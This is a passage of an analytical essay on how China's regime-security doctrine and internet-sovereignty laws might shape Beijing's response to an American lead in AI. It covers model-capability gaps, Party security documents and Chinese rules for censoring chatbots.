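# How China's Regime-Security Doctrine Shapes Its View of a Foreign Lead in AI

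## The question and the sources

China is a one-party state whose governing party, the Chinese Communist Party (the Party), publicly ranks the security of its own rule above every other kind of national security. Scholars use the term "regime security" for the survival of a ruling group or system, as distinct from the safety of the country. A foreign technology could weaken the Party's control over the population without harming China's territory or armed forces, and a government that puts its own survival first would have reason to treat that technology as a grave danger.

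Artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a technology. Suppose a laboratory in the United States had systems that could do research, write software and break into computer networks far better than any Chinese competitor's. China's leaders might see this as a commercial setback, a shift in the military balance or a threat to the Party's rule, and the risks they would run to stop it would depend partly on which they saw. The question is whether the Party's doctrine makes preventive action more likely than the military balance alone would. Preventive action here means harmful action taken now, from covert sabotage to war, to stop a rival's future gain in power.

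### The technology and the institutions

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through an interface it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. At the end of 2026 the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons of open and closed models serve as rough comparisons of the two countries.

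Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to test for it. "AI lead" is a looser term for any margin by which one country is ahead of another in its AI systems or its use of them. A country could have a large lead well before anyone agreed that it had AGI.

On the Chinese side, the Party directs the state. The Party's Central Committee, made up of some 200 senior officials, usually meets about once a year. Between meetings, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee make the main decisions under the general secretary, Xi Jinping. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries and carries out the Party's policy, while the National People's Congress passes the laws. The People's Liberation Army is the Party's armed force and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which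 Xi also chairs. The Ministry of State Security is formally under the State Council but answers to the Party leadership. It handles foreign espionage, counter-espionage and the defence of Party rule at home.

For most of the past decade, other agencies have steered AI policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology led from 2017 to early 2020, followed until late 2022 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and controls its content. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained a larger role. These agencies want different things from AI. A planning agency is responsible for growth and a security ministry for dealing with threats, so a statement from either is weak evidence of what the leadership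 as a whole believes.

### How large the lead is now

Among publicly available models, the gap is a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American laboratory Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. The lag grows every day until the next release, and it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models.

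Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete.

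In cybersecurity, the field closest to espionage and sabotage, the gap is wider. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026), also for Epoch AI, placed the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, that summer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) placed it about four months behind on short tasks that each require a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind in simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

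Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the tests that DeepSeek had selected and reported. CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months on its own suite, which included private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post analyzing 17 tests, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the questions can leak into its training data, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

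CAISI also compared American models directly with Chinese ones, while the other studies compared closed models with open ones. The difference seems to matter little for now, because Chinese companies publish the weights of their strongest or nearly strongest models. In Edwards and Emberson's data, for example, Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored a little higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only through an interface. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the open-weight figures would begin to overstate the American lead.

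There is no clear trend towards a runaway lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average overall lag grew slightly, from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap if it continued. A lag in months is also hard to interpret, because the difference in capability it represents depends on how fast the leader is improving.

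All these figures cover models that outsiders can test, but the leading laboratories hold stronger models that they have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, in private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders of important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and that anyone could download it. GLM-5.3's Chinese developer had caught up within half a year, which counts against the idea of a lasting lead. But for those months an American company decided who could use the capability, and Chinese officials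 had no ordinary way to examine it. Anyone in Beijing estimating the lead therefore has to guess what American laboratories are keeping to themselves.

### What Chinese texts can show

Beijing's view of the gap is harder to establish than the gap's size. The evidence is mostly published texts, which differ greatly in authority. They are ordered below by who issued them.

| Kind of text, from most to least authoritative | What it can show | What it cannot show |
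|---|---|---|
| Central Committee documents and leaders' speeches | The line that all officials must follow | The arguments behind it, or what leaders would do in a given crisis |
| Laws | The powers and duties that the state gives itself | How often officials will use those powers, and against whom |
| State Council white papers | How the government wants others to understand its policy | Its private assessments |
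| Ministers' signed articles | How one ministry turns the general line into tasks for itself | Whether other ministries agree |
| Army newspaper commentary | Ideas that the military leadership allows officers to discuss | Operational plans |
| Academic articles | Detailed reasoning, including disagreement | Whether any leader has read or accepted it |

Even for the sources at the top of the table, the public record is late and incomplete. In February 2023 Xi gave senior officials a long speech on China's model of modernisation. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto 2025) cites the text from the first 2025 issue of *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal of theory, almost two years after the speech. According to Goto, the leadership has not made public the content of the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025, which the Politburo deliberated on in November 2021. That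 strategy would probably be a better guide to the Party's view of foreign technology than any published document.

White papers need care because the government writes them partly for foreign readers. *Sources of instability* (von Sydow 2025) describes them as tools of public communication, which the government uses to signal its priorities, justify its actions and codify changes of strategy. The State Council Information Office issued the first white paper on national security as a whole in May 2025, and one of its stated aims was to share China's experience with other countries. The government had an interest in making China look peaceful and lawful. Goto points to one result of this. The white paper condemns foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders, while Xi has called for Chinese laws that do the same.

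The same white paper is still good evidence of how China's leaders rank threats, and it puts the survival of Party rule first. Goto found that much of the text overlaps with earlier official documents and with speeches by Xi and other leaders. A claim that officials repeat for years, to domestic as well as foreign audiences, is unlikely to be mere display. The leadership's mood is much less certain. Von Sydow saw signs that the leaders worry their grip is weakening. Goto also saw anxiety, but along with confidence that China may overtake the West as a model of government. Both analysts inferred a state of mind from a public text, and nobody outside the leadership can check either inference against what its members tell one another.

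Sources lower in the table tend to be more candid but less authoritative. A minister who writes about a new danger may believe in it and may also want a larger budget. An unsigned editorial in the army's newspaper carries institutional weight, whereas a signed column represents only its author's views. Scholars have the most room to argue, within limits that the Party sets, and foreign readers easily mistake their proposals for policy. Goto quotes one such proposal from Xie Bo, a law professor in Chongqing, who urged China to legislate early on matters such as outer space and military operations abroad.

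However, scholars sometimes influence policy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and of everything their models produced. Chinese researchers held round tables and published objections, and companies lobbied quietly. According to Singer and Sheehan, the final rules of July 2023 adopted many of the experts' suggestions. So academic articles can foreshadow official positions, though it is usually clear only in hindsight which ones did.

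A government that planned to sabotage a foreign laboratory would not announce it, so the absence of such plans from public texts is very weak evidence that none exist. Threatening language is also hard to interpret, since officials may use it to deter an opponent or impress an audience at home.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting the Party's doctrine to push Beijing towards preventive action has five premises:

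1. The Party ranks threats to its own rule above all other threats.
2. It reads a foreign AI lead as a threat of that kind.
3. It expects the lead to be large and lasting.
4. Fear for the regime favours action over waiting.
5. Preventive action could work better than the alternatives.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each one is plausible. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Even if a premise is false, Beijing might still act, because fear of losing a future war might be motive enough without any fear for the regime. The five premises concern what the doctrine adds to that motive.

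Chinese texts give the most direct evidence on how the Party ranks threats, and somewhat less direct evidence on how officials and scholars interpret American advances in AI. They offer little on whether fear would make action more likely or whether action would succeed. Evidence on those two questions has to come mainly from formal models of war, the conduct of earlier governments that feared for their survival, and the practical options open to Beijing.

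## What the Party counts as a threat to its rule

"Political security" is the official Chinese term for the safety of Party rule, the socialist system and the official ideology. *Prepared Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Greitens, 2021) quotes a definition from a 2017 *Qiushi* article, under which officials must protect the socialist system, the Party's leading role and the authority of a Central Committee with Xi at its "core". The white paper of May 2025 gives a similar definition. In the rough English translation posted in *New White Paper* (Erickson, 2025), the core of political security is the security of the regime and the system, and the most fundamental requirement is to keep the Party in power.

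Political security overlaps with the safety of the country, but either can fail without the other. If the Party lost a free election, China would keep its territory and its army, but political security would be gone. If a neighbour seized a disputed reef, China would lose territory while the Party stayed in power. Chinese officials reject this distinction. According to the white paper, the Party, the people and the country form one community, and China would break apart without political security. Officials who reason from that premise will see any danger to the Party as a danger to the nation.

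Public order is also distinct from political security. A burglary disturbs public order without affecting who governs. The Party can treat a petition for political reform as an attack on its right to rule even when the petition causes no disorder.

It is less clear whether a threat to Xi counts as a threat to the Party's rule. The Party removed general secretaries in 1987 and 1989 and stayed in power, so a leader can lose office without the Party losing power. Under the 2017 definition, however, a challenge to Xi is a threat to political security, and Greitens concludes that the doctrine aims to preserve his leading role as well as the Party's. The white paper's definition does not mention him. The difference between a threat to Xi and a threat to the Party could matter in a crisis, because a leader afraid for his own position might accept risks that his colleagues would not.

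### How the Party came to fear losing power in peacetime

In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he hoped for peaceful change in the communist countries. Mao Zedong took this for a strategy and warned his colleagues against it. "Peaceful evolution" became the Party's name for a Western effort to end communist rule through ideas and influence instead of war.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 seemed to confirm the danger. The Soviet state fell without being invaded, despite its vast army and thousands of nuclear weapons. The Party studied the collapse at length. According to Greitens, Xi appears to blame four main failings: weak loyalty to the ideology, corruption, mismanagement of ethnic affairs and too little control over the forces that keep a government in power. A larger arsenal would not have fixed any of these, so this reading of the collapse helps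 explain why China's growing military strength has not made the Party feel safe.

The "colour revolutions" led the Party to give more weight to foreign influence as a threat. Mass protests brought down governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, and Chinese and Russian officials came to see Western funding and training of activists as the cause. On this view, a foreign power can turn real grievances into a change of government without sending soldiers. The idea remains central to Chinese policy. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, notes that China and Russia pledged in February 2022 to oppose colour revolutions together. A few months earlier, the Central Committee had warned of "encirclement, suppression, disruption, and subversion" in its resolution on Party history.

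The most detailed early statement of these fears under Xi is Document No. 9, which the Central Committee's General Office circulated to senior officials in April 2013, five months after he became general secretary. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is an English translation of the leaked text. It lists seven dangerous trends:

- support for Western constitutional democracy, with separate powers, competing parties and an army independent of any party;
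- belief in "universal values" such as Western ideas of freedom and human rights;
- promotion of a civil society outside the Party's control;
- neoliberal economics, including full privatisation;
- the Western idea of a free press;
- "historical nihilism", meaning accounts that discredit the Party's past;
- doubts about market reform or about whether China is still socialist.

The document also attributes a hidden purpose to most of these ideas. It treats the promotion of civil society, for example, as an attempt to dismantle the Party's social foundation. It then links the ideas to foreign and domestic enemies. It says that "Western anti-China forces" and Chinese dissidents echo and rely on one another, and that foreign embassies, media and non-governmental organisations spread Western values and cultivate opponents of the government. Other official texts call these groups "hostile forces".

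The argument is weak on evidence of foreign direction. The document mentions open letters, petitions and demands that officials disclose their assets. Chinese citizens had their own reasons for all of these, and the document does not identify a petition that a foreign government organised. Its case for a common plan rests largely on similarities between what foreigners and Chinese critics say. By that reasoning, almost any demand for political change would show foreign involvement.

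There is good reason to think the text is genuine. ChinaFile's editors were confident of it, and the Chinese authorities later accused the journalist Gao Yu of leaking it. The Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* reports that she confessed on television to passing a "highly confidential document" to a foreign website. A government would be unlikely to treat a forgery as a state secret. ChinaFile's editors were less sure in 2013 whether the document represented the whole leadership or one faction. The faction theory is now hard to sustain, because the text states that the central leadership had approved it and the Party has since repeated the message. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* describes a February 2023 notice, also from the General Office, telling legal scholars to resist constitutional government, the separation of powers and judicial independence.

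### From a speech to a law

On 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new Central National Security Commission, Xi set out what official translations call the "holistic approach to national security". It covered 11 fields of security, including territory, the armed forces, culture and ecology, and made political security their foundation. Greitens found that most of the commission's meetings concerned internal matters, such as the western region of Xinjiang and the effect of Covid-19 on social stability. Many American analysts had expected the commission to resemble the US National Security Council, which deals mainly with foreign policy.

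The following year, the National People's Congress's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) turned the approach into legal duties. Article 3 calls people's security the "tenet" of national security work, political security "the fundamental" and economic security "the basis", with military, cultural and social security as safeguards. Article 15 covers the defence of Party leadership and also orders the state to prevent and punish infiltration and subversion by "overseas forces".

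Article 2 of China's 2015 National Security Law defines national security as a condition in which the major interests of the state, starting with the regime, are relatively free from danger at home and abroad. The definition also includes the ability to maintain that condition. If a foreign power gained a technology that China's defences could not handle, the state would be less able to remain secure. By this definition, China would therefore be less secure even if the foreign power had no hostile plans.

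### The white paper of 2025

The white paper keeps this ranking. It calls people's security the ultimate goal and political security the fundamental task. It largely reconciles the two by rejecting any attempt to separate the Party from the people and presenting Party rule as the condition for everything the people need, although the wording alone could suggest that the people come first and the Party second. Another heading calls for "putting political security first".

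In Erickson's translation of the passage on the Party's governing position, the government "always plans and promotes security in other areas" from the perspective of political security. It seeks to stop "non-political risks" from turning into political ones and to block the channels through which they might do so. Officials therefore see a bank failure or an epidemic both as a problem in its own field and as a possible route to a crisis of Party rule.

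The paper accuses Western anti-China forces of trying to contain China, to "westernize and divide" it (in von Sydow's translation), and to carry out infiltration and sabotage. Westernising here means spreading ideas such as multi-party democracy, and dividing means supporting separatism in places such as Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Von Sydow noticed that the paper is much vaguer about domestic dangers. It does, however, describe the internet's effects on social relations, values and behaviour as a great challenge to stability.

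The paper describes AI differently in several places. Near the beginning, it lists AI with quantum technology and biotechnology among the advances that bring unpredictable risks, affect national security and social stability in all countries, and may reshape global security. Later, it describes AI as an opportunity that China must seize through research and technological self-reliance, since foreigners still control some key technologies. The passage on emerging fields treats AI as something to regulate, and in it the government promises a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety. That passage is the last of five parts in a chapter that begins with the Party's governing position.

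None of these passages describes a foreign lead in AI as a threat to the Party's rule. That reading requires combining two separate statements in the paper: that AI may affect social stability, and that officials must view every field of security from the standpoint of political security. Together, the statements make the reading natural, but they do not show that the leadership has adopted it.

### How the doctrine widens the range of threats

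The holistic approach leads officials to worry about many things, partly because it covers so many fields. It covered 11 in 2014 and 20 by the time of the white paper. Goto's list of them includes food, outer space, the deep sea, data and AI. Once a topic becomes a field of national security, officials have a duty to look for threats in it.

The doctrine also treats internal and external threats as linked. Greitens traces this to an old Chinese phrase that pairs disorder at home with disaster from abroad, with the idea that the first invites the second. In current doctrine, foreign pressure may also stir up unrest at home. Internal threats still take priority. Chen Xiangyang, who directs a research centre on the holistic approach at a think-tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, describes China's approach as "internal as main and external as auxiliary", in Greitens's translation.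 An official trained in this doctrine would ask what a new foreign technology might do inside China as well as on a battlefield.

Finally, the Party prefers to act early. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the slogan was "stability maintenance", which mostly meant containing unrest. *After a Wave of Protests, China's Silent Crackdown* contrasts this with Xi's slogan of "prevention and control". Greitens calls the result preventive repression, in which the state tries to remove political dangers before they appear. Officials compare hostile ideas to viruses and tumours, and speak of immunising the population. Article 9 of the 2015 law gives prevention priority in all national security work.

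Officials who act early must act on weak evidence, because a threat that has not yet developed produces little of it. If they also believe that one missed threat could end the Party's rule, they will tolerate many false alarms. They will rarely discover which alarms were false, because when nothing happens after a crackdown, they can conclude that the crackdown worked.

Xinjiang is the clearest example of how the Party responds to a perceived threat. In early 2017 it greatly expanded the detention and ideological re-education of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and put pressure on Uyghur communities abroad. *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, by Greitens, Lee and Yazici, argues that the change probably came from a new perception of Uyghur links with militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. On this account, a limited change abroad made the leadership feel more vulnerable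 at home, and the state collectively punished a population for what some of its members might do later. The explanation remains an inference because the leaders' discussions are secret. If it is right, the Party is willing to take extreme measures against a danger it has only begun to perceive.

The Xinjiang case is weaker evidence of how the Party would act preventively against a powerful foreign state, because the Party controlled the territory, the police and the courts there, and the people it detained could not retaliate. Most other measures that Greitens attributes to the doctrine are also domestic: new security laws, larger budgets for surveillance, and campaigns against corruption in the army and police. Some do reach abroad, such as the monitoring of Chinese citizens and ethnic minorities in other countries, but they are far less drastic than sabotaging an American laboratory.

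The doctrine also makes the Party hard to reassure. Chinese texts regularly link China's rise to growing danger, on the theory that resistance will increase as the country nears its goals, so success does not remove the sense of threat. Greitens told the senators that foreign governments can do little to reassure the Party. She argued that the United States can take account of China's legitimate interests but cannot and should not guarantee the Party's hold on power.

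### Four hard cases

The doctrine is broad, but its texts leave room to distinguish threats to the Party's rule from other events. An event threatens political security if it attacks the Party's leadership, the socialist system or the official ideology, or if officials think it could develop into such an attack. No official text classifies the following cases in this way, so the answers come from applying that test to the law, Document No. 9 and the white paper.

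Most foreign films are at most a matter of cultural security. Article 23 of the 2015 law requires the state to resist "the impact of harmful culture", and a censor could use it against on-screen violence or sex without thinking about the Party's survival. But a documentary that portrayed the Party's history as a series of crimes would count as a threat, because Document No. 9 treats such history as an attack on the Party's right to rule. The film's message matters more than its origin, since the same document also objects to films on sensitive subjects that private groups make inside China.

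**A trade sanction.** The white paper condemns American tariffs and export controls, and calls China's right to development one of the "red lines" of national security. This is a strong warning, but it appears in the discussion of economic openness, not in the passages on Party rule. A tariff therefore threatens national security but probably not, in itself, political security. It would threaten both if it caused mass unemployment and protests, or if the foreign government demanded political reforms in exchange for lifting it. Sanctions over repression in Xinjiang or Hong Kong are closer still to a political security threat, because the white paper regards foreign pressure over those regions as interference in China's internal affairs.

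Suppose an American company runs thousands of satellites that provide internet access anywhere on Earth. They would be a military threat if an enemy army could use them to communicate, and also a political threat if people in China could use them to get around the state's control of online information. Document No. 9 already says that forbidden ideas enter the country "through the Internet and underground channels". The company's intentions would make little difference, because the same satellites could serve customers, soldiers and dissidents.

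The Party treats a strike over unpaid wages at one factory as a problem of social order and has a standard way to handle it. The white paper tells officials to resolve disputes at the grassroots, and Xi has long praised the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method of enlisting local people to report and settle conflicts before they spread. The strike would become a political-security threat if workers in several cities formed an independent union, because they would then have an organisation outside the Party's control. Foreign funding would make matters worse for the strikers, because officials would see it as the link between domestic discontent and hostile forces that the doctrine leads them to expect.

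The Party therefore treats a case as political if it could weaken the Party's authority or help its opponents to organise, and foreign origin is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A large American lead in AI most closely resembles the satellite network, since the same systems could have commercial, military and political uses. Whether Beijing saw the lead as a threat to Party rule would depend on whether officials could identify a way for it to have either effect. They might point to what AI systems tell Chinese users, or to the use of AI to break into the networks that the police and the Party rely on. A lead in drug discovery or factory automation would be much harder to see as a political threat.

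### Fear, bureaucratic interest or confidence

The Chinese government presents the doctrine as defensive. According to the white paper, China relies on its own strength, seeks common security with other countries, and opposes stretching the concept of security, using security to coerce others, and pursuing absolute security. The government describes its 20 fields as a way to coordinate its work at home, not as an example of this stretching, and directs that criticism only at countries that cite security to justify tariffs and technology bans. The distinction is real but weak, because China uses its own security laws against foreign companies. Greitens notes that some Chinese scholars have also begun to consider the risks of treating too many things as security problems.

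The white paper falsely claims that China has never started a war or conflict. Hope (2025) dismisses the claim in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, and the obvious counterexample is China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, although Beijing calls it a counterattack in self-defence. Governments often describe their own use of force as defensive, and many believe it, so a sincerely defensive doctrine can still lead to an attack.

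Outside scholars disagree about what drives the doctrine. Von Sydow emphasises fear, and reads the stress on regime security as a sign that the leadership is preparing for a more volatile future in which it may need "extraordinary defensive measures". Hope also sees a deep fear of disorder in the Party's ideology, but finds that the white paper mainly expresses confidence that history is moving in the Party's favour. A Chinese official similarly told China Daily that the paper was proof of "unwavering confidence in resisting external containment". That remark is weak evidence, because an official would be unlikely to tell a state newspaper that the leadership was afraid.

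McGregor, in *World According to Xi Jinping*, offers a simpler explanation for China's assertiveness abroad, which is that the Party has long had the same aims and Xi can pursue them more aggressively because he has more economic, military and diplomatic power. If so, a tougher foreign policy need not mean China's leaders have become more frightened.

Bureaucratic interest probably also shapes what the Party counts as a threat. The security agencies have gained a great deal from the doctrine. Greitens describes national security commissions down to the county level, new university institutes for national security studies, and a growing public role for the Ministry of State Security. These institutions have reasons to keep finding threats, whatever the leaders believe. But Xi set up the central commission and launched the doctrine himself before most of these institutions existed, so bureaucratic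 interest explains the doctrine's growth better than its origin.

The best evidence that the Party is afraid is its willingness to sacrifice economic gains for security. In 2023 the Ministry of State Security reportedly led a crackdown on foreign companies in China, at a time when the government wanted foreign investment. By then, Party leaders had stopped giving growth clear priority and were calling security the "prerequisite" for development. Confidence alone does not explain this sacrifice, but it may still shape how the Party responds to rivals abroad. Leaders who fear their own population but are convinced that the West is in long-term decline could combine harsh repression at home with patience towards the United States. A large and lasting American lead in AI would strain that patience by giving them reason to doubt that waiting would favour them.

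## Internet sovereignty and foreign AI models

"Internet sovereignty" is the claim that each state may govern the networks, data and information within its borders and refuse outside interference. It is the Party's main doctrine for keeping foreign influence off Chinese networks, and it concerns who decides what circulates. It differs from cybersecurity, which protects computer systems from intruders and breakdowns, and from data protection, which limits what companies and officials may do with personal information.

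*人民日报头版刊文：“互联网这一关必须要过* (2026), a front-page article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, treats cybersecurity, data protection and internet sovereignty as parts of one task. It gives an example of each. Foreign hackers attacked the computers of the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin more than 270,000 times, which is a cybersecurity problem. Volunteers in rural Anhui told villagers to delete apps that might leak their personal details, which is data protection. An official website debunked an online rumour that a famous wooden pagoda was about to come down, and internet sovereignty is the claim that only the Chinese state may decide whether such a rumour stays online. Chinese laws often group the three together as well, so a text about "network security" may be about hackers, privacy or political speech.

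### From a white paper to a law

The term "internet sovereignty" entered official Chinese usage in June 2010, in the State Council white paper "The Internet in China". China Media Project's *Internet sovereignty* (2015) explains that under this principle China reserves the right to control information crossing its borders, even at the expense of people outside them. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, noted in an interview excerpted by China Digital Times that some American academics in the 1990s had used the phrase to mean the opposite, that the internet should govern itself.

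The English text of the white paper, Xinhua's *Full Text* (2010), states that the internet within Chinese territory is "under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty". It covers hacking and forbidden information in separate passages under the same heading of internet security. Forbidden information includes anything that subverts state power, spreads rumours or promotes "superstitious ideas". A later chapter adds that the internet of various countries "belongs to different sovereignties". The wording needs some caution because the CECC, a US government commission, warned in *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010) that the English version in China Daily appeared to depart from the original.

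The National Cyberspace Security Strategy, which the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2016, went much further. Its first task is to defend sovereignty in cyberspace, and it permits economic, administrative, technological, legal, diplomatic and military means. It also commits the government to opposing any use of networks to subvert state power. The strategy comes closer than any other text on internet sovereignty to linking foreign political influence online with the use of force. But it sets no threshold for military action and doesn't name any technology, so it shows only that the government has kept military action as an option.

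The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, made the doctrine enforceable. Its first article lists protecting "cyberspace sovereignty" among the law's purposes, and a later one directs the authorities to block forbidden information from abroad. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, adding clauses on AI. As quoted in People's Daily, these mostly promote the technology by committing the state to build up training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and use AI to protect networks. The amendment also wrote Party leadership and the holistic approach into the law, and extended the state's power to punish people abroad from attacks on critical infrastructure to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity.

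In November 2022, between the law's passage and its amendment, China published a white paper for foreign readers, "Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace". It presents sovereignty as every country's right to choose how it develops and governs the internet. Many governments can accept that principle, but it leaves open what a state may do about a service that operates lawfully in one country and reaches users in another.

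### Xi's "hurdle"

Xi has tied the internet to the Party's survival more bluntly than any of these documents. He says that a party that cannot get past the hurdle of the internet cannot get past the hurdle of long-term rule. 張 (2026), in *不想下台就要「禁評」！ 習近平：沒過互聯網這一關就過不了長期執政這關*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, traces the latest version of this warning to a speech at a Politburo study session on 28 November 2025, which *Qiushi* published on 30 November 2026. Xi added that he was not scaremongering and that he had said this many times. He had used nearly the same words in a speech to the Politburo in January 2019.

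Xi explained his reasoning in an earlier speech, in April 2016. In China Daily's English text, *Let a Healthy Internet Guide and Reflect Public Opinion* (2016), he said that the internet shapes how people see their country, their society and their own lives, and that a society without common ideals and goals will never succeed. The main danger he describes is that people will stop agreeing with the Party, with crime and espionage secondary.

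The 2025 speech was mainly about live-streaming, celebrity fan clubs, online bullying and rumours within China. AI came up as something to label and regulate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the official report of the session as *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*. The translation comes with the assessment that Xi seems to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it, which counts against the idea that the leadership already regards AI as a danger to its rule. In November 2026, an article in People's Daily opened with AI's transformation of the internet and then repeated Xi's warning. The Party's own newspaper therefore now counts AI as part of the hurdle, though the article does not single out foreign AI.

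### What Chinese scholars mean by the term

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who helped design China's system of internet filters, gave the doctrine its most developed legal theory in his book *Cyberspace Sovereignty* (2018 in English). He derives four rights from the sovereignty that states have on land. A state may run its network without depending on another state (independence), take part equally in international governance (equality), defend its network against attack (self-defence), and regulate the equipment, data and users on it (jurisdiction). Fang defines the network's border as all the ports at which a country's network equipment connects directly to equipment in another country. On this theory, a government can guard that border much as it guards its coast, by inspecting what comes through.

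Hao Yeli, a retired major general, offers a more conciliatory version in *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (2017). She argues that the state, its citizens and the international community each see the issue differently, and that much of the disagreement comes from considering only one of these perspectives. Her proposed compromise divides cyberspace into layers. States could accept common rules for the physical layer of cables and equipment, and share governance of the applications that run on it. They would make no concessions on the core layer, which covers the regime, the law, political security and ideology.

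AI fits neither theory well. A model file can cross one of Fang's ports once and then run inside the country for years. A chatbot belongs to Hao's application layer when it translates a contract and to her core layer when the same user asks about the Party's history. A government therefore could not share governance of the chatbot without conceding something in the core layer.

These are only two of many positions in the debate. In *China's Solution to Global Cyber Governance* (2017), Zeng, Stevens and Chen surveyed the Chinese-language literature and found the idea underdeveloped, with substantial disagreement about what internet sovereignty is and how to put it into practice. They attribute this to the way the Party makes policy, in which leaders often introduce a phrase before anyone has defined it, and scholars and officials then compete to define it. Later laws have settled some of the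 practical questions, but the doctrine is still vague enough for officials to extend it to AI without rewording it. The vagueness also means that the doctrine does not commit them to any particular response.

### How control moves from pages to models

A censor can read a web page and add it to a blocklist before anyone requests it, because the page already exists at an address with fixed contents. A chatbot composes each answer when the user asks and may word it differently the next time, so a censor cannot list its answers in advance.

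That leaves four places where the state can intervene, and Chinese regulation covers all of them: the data the model learns from, the further training that shapes its behaviour, the filters that check questions and answers, and the licence a company needs before it can offer the service.

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the softened final version of the 2023 draft that Chinese experts and companies had objected to. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and purely internal use. The Cyberspace Administration can have a service from abroad blocked if it breaks the rules.

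*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes GB/T 45654-2025, the technical standard that defines these duties in numerical terms.

| Stage | What the standard asks of a provider |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or undesirable |
| Checking training data | Inspect at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand; at least 96% must be acceptable (98% with automated sampling) |
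| Testing answers | Keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk; at least 90% of answers to a random 1,000 must be acceptable |
| Testing refusals | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions, and fewer than 5% of permitted ones |

The risks include terrorism, obscenity and breaches of privacy, but the largest group is violations of core socialist values. A companion set of test questions from Fudan University and a state standards institute lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" in that group.

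The state also gives up some control by allowing chatbots, because a model can pass the standard while answering one forbidden question in twenty. At that rate, a million forbidden questions would produce 50,000 answers that the censors did not want, unless a filter caught them. Officials presumably limit how often a model can refuse permitted questions because they want chatbots that people will use.

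### The safety framework and its view of foreign models

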